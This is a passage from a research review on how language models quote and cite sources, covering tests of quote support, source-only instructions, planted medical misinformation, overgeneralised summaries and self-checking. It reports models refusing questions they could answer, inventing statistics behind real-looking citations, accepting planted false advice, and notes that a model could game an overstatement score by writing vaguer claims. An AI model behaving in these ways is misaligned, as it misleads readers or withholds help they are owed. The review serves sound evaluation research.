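1. A model picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. Software checked whether a citation followed each claim.
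3. Software looked for the quoted words in the cited section, allowing an ellipsis and small differences in capitals, symbols and formatting.
4. A model judge read the question, the claim and its quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check, for eight of the models.

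| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | Quotes support every point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

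Eleven of the 14 models attached exact quotes to more than 90% of their claims, but none had quotes that fully supported more than 78% of them. Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but its quotes fully supported only slightly more than a third of its claims.

Many of the weakest models' claims failed the earlier checks, partly because of formatting. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, while the researchers credited a citation only to the claim just before it. Letting each citation count for up to five preceding claims raises the share of GPT-4.1-mini's claims with a citation from 50% to 86%. Only 63% would then have an exact quote, so formatting explains only part of the failures.

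Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the pairs and the other on 89%. In every disagreement, the judge had rated the claim as less well supported than the researcher had, so the true rates of full support may be somewhat higher than those in the table. However, a different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter and found full support for 30% of the Opus claims that had an exact quote, compared with 38% for the main judge.

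Results also varied between runs. Opus scored 37% on the first run and 43% on both repeats of the whole test, and GPT-5.4 scored between 76% and 81% over the three runs. The gap between the two models is much larger than this variation.

### What the quotes leave out

In one answer, Opus advised telling a woman that 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", could lower her chance of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The attached quote recommends counselling about that dose for that purpose but does not mention 12 weeks, so a nurse who wanted to confirm when to start would still have to open the guideline.

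Zhang and colleagues sorted such shortfalls into four types. The table gives an example of each type and the type's share of the 3,145 shortfalls across all 14 models. The aspirin example is real, and the others are illustrations.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Unsupported addition | The claim adds a starting date that the quote does not mention | 87% |
| Inflated strength | The quote says doctors "may consider" a drug, and the claim says they should prescribe it | 9% |
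| Widened scope | The quote gives advice for people with diabetes, and the claim applies it to everyone | 4% |
| Association turned into cause | The quote says active people have lower blood pressure, and the claim says activity lowers it | 0.4% |

A longer quote can often fix an unsupported addition. It is much less likely to fix the other types, because the claim is too strong for the evidence and needs rewording. The last type may be rare here because clinical guidelines are mostly recommendations. It could well be more common in summaries of research papers, which report many associations.

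An unsupported addition, such as the 12-week starting date, could come from a part of the guideline that the model read but did not quote. To find out how often this happened, Zhang and colleagues gave another model each partly supported claim that contained an addition, along with all the guideline sections the original model had read. They asked it to copy out passages that supported the whole claim, and software confirmed that the passages were real.

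This recovery test found support for 316 of the 345 Opus claims it covered, raising the share of claims with full support from 37% to 85%. Of the 98 claims still without full support, 13 had no exact quote, 54 went further than their quotes did, 2 had quotes that supported none of the claim, and 29 were claims for which the recovery test found no evidence. The 85% depends on a model's judgement of what counts as support, but it strongly suggests that when a claim first lacked full support, the quote was usually too short or badly chosen. The original 37% therefore doesn't mean that Opus invented the other claims.

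Opus also wrote longer sentences than most of the other models, and a longer sentence contains more details that the judge can find unsupported. Just over half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4. Length explains only part of the gap, because even among claims of fewer than 25 words, the quotes fully supported 59% of Opus's and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

The score therefore penalizes detailed sentences, and a model could raise it by putting less information in each sentence. After recovery, Opus had 560 fully supported claims, while GPT-5-mini, which had the highest original score, had 527. Opus gave readers at least as much supported information, but they had to find more of the evidence themselves.

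### Asking for fuller quotes

The original prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", which may have encouraged models to quote too little. Zhang and colleagues replaced that wording with a request for a passage that supports every point of the claim, then reran all the models. Among claims with an exact quote, the fully supported share rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. The quotes became about 27% longer.

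The benefit is smaller when measured as a share of all claims, averaging about 9 points. It falls to about 7 points if the baseline is the average of the three runs with the original prompt, because the published comparison used a fairly low run. Opus rose from an average of 41% to 54%.

GPT-4.1-mini got worse overall. Under the new instruction, it provided exact quotes with only 21% of its claims, down from 36%, and its share of claims with full support fell from 13% to 8%. The change is probably still worth making for a capable model, since it requires only one line in a prompt and some extra reading.

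Every model in the study had to quote under both prompts. With no comparable answers written without quotes, the results cannot show whether quoting reduces errors. The study measures how easily a reader can verify an answer, not whether the medical advice is correct. The questions also favoured the models because the guidelines contained the answers.

### Comparing answers with and without quotes

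Few controlled experiments isolate the effect of quoting, and they provide little evidence on whether it makes answers more accurate or more complete. The closest comparison is in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024). It used 480 questions, including web searches, medical queries and problems that required combining several facts. GPT-4 answered each question almost entirely in quotes, then rewrote the answer in other versions. One paraphrased the quotes while keeping all their content, another condensed them, and another could add information.

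Thirty-one trained raters judged whether the citations in each sentence supported everything it stated. A sentence could fail because it had no citation, which a reader notices at once, or because its citations did not fully support it, which takes longer to discover. The last column of the table counts only sentences that had citations but failed.

| Version | Average words | Sentences without full support | Sentences with a citation that fell short |
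|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quoted | 57 | 9.7% | 3.1% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Condensed | 33 | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Free to add information | 38 | 23.8% | 13.8% |

Paraphrasing hardly changed the overall failure rate, but it more than doubled the share of sentences with an inadequate citation. Raters also took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. The comparison somewhat favours quotation, because the researchers generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the draft with the fewest unquoted words. They also used software to match the citations in the quoted answers, while GPT-4 chose the citations for the paraphrased answers and may have chosen some badly.

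The rewritten answers were more useful to readers. When raters gave a quoted answer less than the top mark for usefulness, its condensed rewrite got the top mark 90% of the time. Some quoted answers gave the facts but not the conclusion. Asked whether two films had directors from the same country, GPT-4 quoted two sources, one identifying the first director as Argentine and the other identifying the second as British, but never answered "no". This fault appeared in about half of the low-rated quoted answers to questions that required combining facts.

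All four versions started from the same quotes, so the experiment tests how to present evidence rather than whether finding quotes first improves an answer. Raters did not check whether the answers were true, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that require copying with two conventional prompts, one of which asked for citations. With DeepSeek-V3, answers made only of copied sentences scored 91 out of 100 for agreement with the source, against 72 and 75 for the conventional prompts. Automatic scores of this kind favour copying almost by definition, and they do not measure what an answer left out.

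A model judge also compared the answers in pairs, looking for distorted facts and false causal links. The comparisons produced chess-style ratings, in which a higher number means more wins. With DeepSeek-V3, answers made of copied sentences rated 1,573, while answers from both conventional prompts rated about 1,477. When the prompt let the model add short linking phrases between the copied sentences, the rating fell to 1,390, below both conventional prompts. The same drop appeared with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers did not intend these phrases to add facts, but a word such as "therefore" can connect two accurate quotes in a way the source does not.

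Other comparisons are less informative. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and a smaller version with three prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge notes, one of which asked for quotes first. Changing the prompt altered the extracted main reason for admission in roughly one note in eight, while changing the model altered it in close to half. The experiment had no human labels, so it cannot show which prompt was most accurate. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) uses interview records to predict people's answers. An early run found no detectable advantage for quotes over a paraphrase, but the paper describes that run as unverified.

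*Verifiable by Design* (2024) reports that models trained to quote text from their pretraining data became more truthful without losing performance on other tasks. The training made them copy more from Wikipedia, so the benefit may come from the quality of that text as well as from quotation itself.

### Choosing the wrong passage

Span-only systems answer only with text quoted from sources, so any remaining errors come from the search, the choice of passage or the source itself. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied one such system, VerbatimRAG, to more than 114,000 papers on computational linguistics. They describe the result as "hallucination-free question answering".

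To test how well models choose passages, the researchers took 20 queries and the five sections that the search program ranked highest for each. They highlighted the text that would help answer the query and compared it with the models' selections. *Precision* is the share of the selected words that the researchers had also highlighted, and *recall* is the share of the highlighted words that the model selected. The F1 score combines the two:

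F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best system was a small model trained for the task. Of the words it displayed, 65.4% were ones the researchers had chosen (precision), and it displayed 45.4% of all the words they had chosen (recall). Its F1 was 53.6, compared with 48.7 for GLM-5, the best general language model.

Systems can also display text when they should display nothing. Of the 100 sections, 53 contained nothing relevant. One version of Mistral Small selected text from 65 sections, so at least 18 of those selections came from irrelevant sections. For a query about the number of training examples left after "downsampling" (discarding part of a dataset), several systems selected text from a section that gave dataset sizes but did not discuss downsampling. A reader could easily mistake a genuine figure in such a passage for the answer to the query.

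An F1 of 53.6 measures how closely the selected text matched the researchers' own highlights, not the percentage of answers that were correct. The researchers found highlighting difficult and subjective, so another expert would probably have chosen different text. With only 100 sections, the differences between systems are also uncertain. The search program can cause errors too. For a query based on a 1991 paper about parsing, none of the five sections it returned came from that paper, so even a perfect selector could not have quoted it.

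### Exact words that mislead

A relevant passage can still mislead when quoted out of context. Worledge and colleagues found that only three of 1,383 quoted citations failed to support any part of their sentence, and all three were out of context. In one case, a user asked about the right to property under India's constitution. GPT-4 quoted a web page as stating that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The page was an exam question, and the quoted words were one of the statements students had to judge true or false, so they were not presented as fact, though they might be correct.

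Earlier work found that summaries made entirely of copied sentences can also mislead. Suppose an article describes a new drug, then an older one, followed by the sentence "It caused fainting in a third of patients." If a summary copies the sentence about the new drug and then this one, "it" seems to refer to the new drug. A check for exact quotation would pass this summary because every word matches the source. Checking whether the passage supports the claim also requires care. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models checking legal citations can accept a page just because it is on the right topic.

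Menick and colleagues saw related errors when they gave GopherCite questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters judged 59% of one version's answers to these questions plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. The requirement to quote may itself encourage such answers, because a model that must support every answer with a quote can cite the slogan but may find no web page denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings.

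## Experiments with source-only answers and limits on extrapolation

A source-only instruction combines three requests: use the supplied documents, ignore what was learned in training, and decline if the documents lack the answer. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading text, notes that its version of the instruction changes all three behaviours together. Comparing results with and without the instruction therefore can't show which request made the difference.

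The documents may not contain the answer, may contradict what the model knows, or may be false. Even when they are accurate and complete, the model can draw a broader or stronger conclusion than they support.

### Documents that answer part of a question

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Without instructions on how to use the material, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. Both also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the covered parts. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut the rates on the parts it didn't cover to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

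The instruction had no visible downside for Haiku, but Llama withheld answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the material falls short. Suppose users ask about 1,000 points and the material covers 950. At these rates, the instruction would prevent about 42 unsupported claims on the other 50 points and lose about 66 answers that the material supported. It might also remove some unsupported claims from the covered parts, which would make the trade-off more favorable.

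Under the instruction, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors were claims stronger than the material supported. The study's model judge is least reliable on such claims, so it probably missed some.

A model trained to answer "I don't know" may still need an instruction to do so. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left the instruction out of every test prompt, the model got none of the unanswerable questions right. They recommend that developers always include it.

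Models can also be too cautious. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when every retrieved document was irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. The wording of a strict prompt may matter little here. In the experiment from *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* that supplied no facts, a reworded strict prompt scored 0.019, slightly below the original's 0.035.

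*RefusalBench* (2025) tests for both kinds of error by altering documents. For example, it replaces a price with "an undisclosed amount", or asks how the second Mars rover compared when the text describes only the first. According to *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, RefusalBench found that models were often overconfident or overcautious.

Models that run their own searches can also keep looking. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) gave ten leading models questions that required a chain of searches but could not be answered as asked. The best score for refusing correctly while searching was 42.9%. Failed attempts ended in either a hallucinated answer or an exhausted search.

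### Whether the documents are sufficient

Researchers need to know whether a wrong answer came from the model or from inadequate documents. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a document sufficient for a question if a reader could construct a plausible, definite answer from it. The answer need not be true, so a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer.

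For instance, a text that states only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient, even though it never mentions France and the reader has to know that no train runs from Texas to Marseille. Even a strict source-only answer therefore relies on some outside knowledge.

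The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether documents were sufficient to answer a question, and it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then examined three sets of questions. In one, which required combining several facts, more than half of the questions came with insufficient documents.

Supplying documents made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o dropped only from 34% to 31%. Some of this decline is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents were insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

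The models also answered correctly in between 35% and 62% of these cases. Some of the answers were facts learned in training, and others were probably lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. A system that blocked every answer without sufficient documents would lose all of these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence and withheld the answers with the lowest combined scores. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of one set of questions, this raised the accuracy of its answers by over 5 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma 27B on another set, it made no difference. The researchers also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but these still hallucinated more often than they abstained. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

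### Conflicting and planted information

If the only document is false, a model that follows a source-only instruction will repeat the falsehood. In its grading, *MisleadQA* treats the misleading answer as the one the instruction requires when a question comes with only a misleading passage.

A team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested an instruction with nearly the opposite effect. Physicians wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. The team gave the cases to six models, first with no guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. They counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real.

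The table shows the rates from the original *Communications Medicine* study, as reported in Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). The last row comes from *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers.

| Model | Hallucinated without caution | Hallucinated with caution |
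|---|---:|---:|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, in the follow-up | 65% | 8% |

In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a senior author says errors fell "nearly in half". This overstates the average drop, which was a third, although GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a caution but much better with one, so its high default error rate does not reflect an inability to reject false claims in its input.

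A response could avoid a hallucination either by questioning the invented term or by not mentioning it. A doctor who had mistyped the name of a real test would benefit from the first kind of response but might learn nothing from the second. The hallucination rate also doesn't measure whether the caution made models doubt real symptoms and tests, because it covers only the invented detail in each case.

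The same group later planted false advice in real hospital discharge notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one altered note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which several models treated as ordinary guidance. A summary stating that "the note advises cold milk" would be faithful to the document, but the model needs outside knowledge to warn that the advice is unsafe, and a strict source-only instruction forbids using it. For medical notes, it may be better to let the model add a warning but require it to keep the warning separate from the summary.

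### Conclusions wider than the source

A summary can stay within its source's subject matter and still claim more than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three changes:

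- a finding about a particular group becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the past tense moves into the present tense
- a description of a result becomes a recommendation

One original text reported that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the period and the other treatments.

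Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion of any of these kinds. The table shows how many summaries did, for the six models the researchers tested with both a simple request and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
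| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction backfired on every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. The instruction also did not specify which wording would count as inaccurate.

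Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalized, but this does not show that there was no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice the number in the originals, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Three of the models also summarized the full articles, for which the researchers had summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates how many times more likely an outcome is when that outcome is common. If 20% of the experts' summaries generalized, the models' share would be about 55%, less than three times as high. The experts were writing for other doctors,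 and university press offices might well generalize more.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the wider conclusions were justified. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a generalization, though many readers would see little difference. Some generalizations are useful, since a patient wants to know what a trial means for treatment today. The measure is therefore a fair test of how far a summary departs from its source, but it doesn't establish how many readers would be misled.

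Setting the randomness of the models' output to its lowest level cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. A similar change had almost no effect on how models handled the planted medical details. Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense. This instruction is easier to follow than a general request for accuracy, but it would not restore a missing dose or time limit.

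They tested the newest of their models in March 2025, and the tendency may have changed since. In the rewriting experiment described earlier, the much newer GPT-6-astra sometimes made the opposite mistake and narrowed sound claims.

### Scoring overstatement

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that scores how far a claim goes beyond the evidence in the same paper. They began with 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. A panel of eight models picked out each paper's claims from its abstract and introduction, then searched the rest of the paper for relevant text, tables and figures.

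Each model then scored every claim from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each of the paper's peer reviews. Including the reviews raised the scores slightly on average. The researchers trained smaller models to predict these scores. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the panel's average score and were off by 0.15 on average.

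To test whether wording alone could change the score, they took a claim from a paper about embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences and can be pictured as points in space. They varied the wording of the claim and kept the evidence the same. The table paraphrases the four versions.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---:|
| We formally prove that training makes the points converge at the centre | 0.85 |
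| The points consistently move inward, which clarifies under-represented regions | 0.6 |
| The points move towards the centre, and more areas are now better defined | 0.2 |
| Our observations suggest that inward movement is one of several influences on how the space is organised | 0.1 |

The highest score is easy to justify, because the paper contains experiments and no formal proof. The lowest score goes to the claim that commits the authors to the least, so the scale rewards vagueness, as claim counts do. A system trained to minimise the score could learn to understate good results. The difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is smaller than the model's average error, so it means little for a single claim.

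Models produced the reference scores, with only a small human check. Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

### Tracing errors through research agents

In a *deep research* system, several AI agents search the web and write a long report with citations. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes from that material, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A claim can drift further from its source at each step.

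Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's sentences with the material that the agent had received. Their method, which uses a model judge, sorts errors into four types:

- *hallucination*: the material does not fully support the sentence
- *uncited input reliance*: the material supports the sentence, but only through passages that had no citation
- *uncited output*: the agent had cited material but gave no citation
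- *insufficient citations*: the agent left out some of the citations needed to support the sentence

The method traces an error in the final report by first checking the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent used its material correctly, the method checks the agent that supplied the material, and so on back to the web page. On 50 sentences, its verdicts on individual agents matched human labels 76% of the time. The table shows results for three leading open-source systems, each tested on 20 research requests.

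| System | Claims supported by their citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations, which does not mean the claims were invented. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often invented a statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

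AI-Q's orchestrator made errors in 31% of the sentences sampled from its work, compared with 71% for the researcher, yet the method attributed most errors in the final report to the orchestrator. This may be partly because the orchestrator did not use all of the researcher's notes. The tracing also stops at the first fault it finds, so if the orchestrator dropped a citation, the method can miss that the researcher had already made up the claim.

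Agents were most reliable when they handled one document at a time. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 4% of the passages it extracted from single pages but in 62% of the sentences it wrote to summarise several pages together.

The researchers then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 requests. One added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, and the score for overall report quality stayed at 52.6. The other gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages in place of the researcher's notes, which raised support to 69.7% and left quality almost unchanged at 52.4. The stable quality scores suggest that support did not rise just because the reports left out useful material. But the standard errors on the support figures were 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for much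 of a 5-point gain.

### When an inference helps the reader

Some questions have answers that the documents support but don't state directly. Joren and colleagues give the example of how many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. A model can work this out by comparing lists of events and winners, and the documents fully support the result. A source-only instruction should allow this reasoning, but a model that interprets the instruction too strictly may refuse to answer.

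Another of their questions asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The documents describe this as a video game and name Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but they don't state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A model that kept strictly to the documents could decline, which would avoid an unsupported claim but leave the reader without an answer. If it answered "Walt Disney" without explanation, it would probably be right, but the reader could not tell that the answer depended on an assumption.

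A labelled inference is more useful because it gives the reader a likely answer and shows which step to check. For example, a model could write, "The documents name Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse. They do not state which series the game belongs to, but its title suggests the Mickey Mouse series. If so, the answer is Walt Disney."

The inference is worth including because the title is good evidence and a mistake would do little harm. But if a discharge note omitted a drug's dose, even a labelled guess could lead a patient to take the wrong amount, so the model should instead point out that the dose is missing.

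## Experiments with checking figures, names and references

Deciding whether the word "lowers" overstates a study's result takes judgement. Figures, names, dates and references are easier to check, because a person or program can usually match them with the source, look them up or recompute them.

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a simple check. Models extract values such as efficiency from papers on solar cells, and software then searches the paper for each number and deletes any it can't find. Papers format numbers differently, so an extracted 21.3% also passes if the paper contains 0.213 or just 21%. This avoids deleting correct values, but it would also accept a decimal place the model had made up. The search also doesn't check whether the 21.3% in the paper belongs to the same solar cell.

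The software also recalculates each cell's efficiency from its other measurements. Of the entries that models extracted, 99.6% pass this test, compared with 82.2% of those that people compiled by hand. This comparison overstates the models' advantage, because the system enforces the test when it adds their entries.

### A checking pass, step by step

A fuller check of a draft has five steps:

1. List every figure, name, date and reference, along with the claim it belongs to.
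2. Find the passage in the source that each one should come from.
3. Compare the value, and also the unit, the population and the period.
4. Recompute totals, percentages and differences.
5. Correct any detail that the source contradicts, and delete any that it doesn't support.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two models from different companies each list the numerical statements in a scientific paper. Ordinary code then runs eleven kinds of check, such as whether a table row adds up to its printed total and whether the abstract agrees with the body.

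A search for matching numbers would delete a correct average that the writer calculated from a table. *T2R-bench* (2025) avoids this by turning each number in a report into a question, which three models answer by writing code that runs on the original table.

The third step needs the most care. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) warns that a model can cite the right dataset but give the wrong figure. For example, the model might report that the Philippine economy grew by 6% in 2024 when the official figure is 5.7%. The checker needs a rule for deciding whether 6% is an error or acceptable rounding.

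A figure can also match the source exactly and still be wrong. Suppose the invented blood-pressure study also reports that 160 of its 212 adults completed the 12 weeks, and that 40 of those 160 (25%) reached a normal reading. The draft reads: "Of the 212 adults, 25% reached a normal reading." Both numbers are in the source, so searching for them there won't reveal that the 25% refers to the 160 who finished.

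Recomputing reveals the error, because 25% of 212 is 53 people, compared with only 40 in the source. Changing the figure to 19% (40 ÷ 212) could also mislead by suggesting that none of the 52 people who left the study reached a normal reading. The accurate version is "40 of the 160 adults who completed the study (25%) reached a normal reading."

### Whether a model repeats its own mistakes

The easiest way to check a draft is to ask the model that wrote it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write a draft, write questions that test its claims, answer them and then revise the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

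The model must answer the questions without seeing its draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's errors. On questions asking for lists of people, the most precise version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The results were better for biographies, where the supported share of facts rose from 56% to 71% while the number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The number of supported facts therefore fell only from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, so most of the lost facts were unsupported.

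*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models overlook errors because the errors appear in their own answers. The experiment placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's answer. A model that recovered from 80 of 100 mistakes in the user's message and 28 of 100 in its own answer would have a "blind spot" of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%.

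Those mistakes were mostly planted ones in arithmetic and mathematics. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Presenting a draft as another writer's work may therefore do little to help models catch the errors that matter in practice.

Reconsidering an answer without new information often does not improve it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to reconsider their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while GPT-4o's fell from 80.1% to 78.7%. When estimating film ratings from reviews, all five models in the main experiment did worse after reconsidering. Newer GPT-5 models showed the same pattern. These tasks test reasoning and judgement, so the results may not fully apply to checking names and dates.

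*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass uses that the first did not. Asking separate questions can bring out a fact that the model stores but did not use, but it can't correct a falsehood that the model has learned as fact.

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained small models to question their own answers and decline to answer when the results were inconsistent. The table shows right and wrong answers per 100 trivia questions for one version of this training and two simpler methods.

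| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 67.1 | 32.2 | 79.9 | 14.8 |
| Training to refuse questions it had got wrong | 52.9 | 7.9 | 70.2 | 9.5 |
| Declining when repeated answers disagree | 54.9 | 6.9 | 58.4 | 2.1 |
| Training to check itself | 60.9 | 9.8 | 75.0 | 10.1 |

For Qwen, self-checking removed 22 wrong answers and 6 right ones, a much better trade-off than with refusal training. For Llama, it removed about 5 of each. Both models made fewer errors by declining more questions, not by answering more of them correctly.

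### Revising with outside evidence

A search can supply facts the model doesn't know. *RARR* (2022) introduced a system that looks for evidence on a draft's claims and edits those the evidence doesn't support. The system raised the share of supported claims by up to 13 percentage points while changing 10–20% of the text. It preserved the writer's intended meaning over 90% of the time, compared with 6–40% for two rival editing systems.

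Evidence can also lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 25,870 questions from memory and then revise each answer using search results. Depending on the search method, revision corrected 9.3% to 13.4% of all answers and made 3.1% to 3.3% wrong. Only 47% of the drafts were right, so revision spoiled about one in 15 of the correct ones. In one case, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top search result confirmed this, but the model switched to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentioned.

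The researchers trained a program to predict when revision would help. It raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points compared with always revising, but still let through 38–46% of the harmful changes. Another approach did about two points better. The model wrote a new answer from the search results without seeing its draft, and a program then chose between the two.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined a checking system's decisions claim by claim in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim the checker rejected. The researchers ran every question three times under each of four search settings, then reviewed all 606 initial rejections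 by hand.

Only 284 of the rejected claims (47%) were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the remaining 87 matched a different source or a different version of a guideline. The 284 errors included repeats, and 59 were distinct. Of these, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and 6 applied a correct statement to the wrong population.

Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 errors and made 8 others more defensible by weakening them. But the checker had also rejected 75 distinct claims that were correct, and rewriting turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. The researchers counted 49 errors in the final answers, 17 of which came from the corrections.

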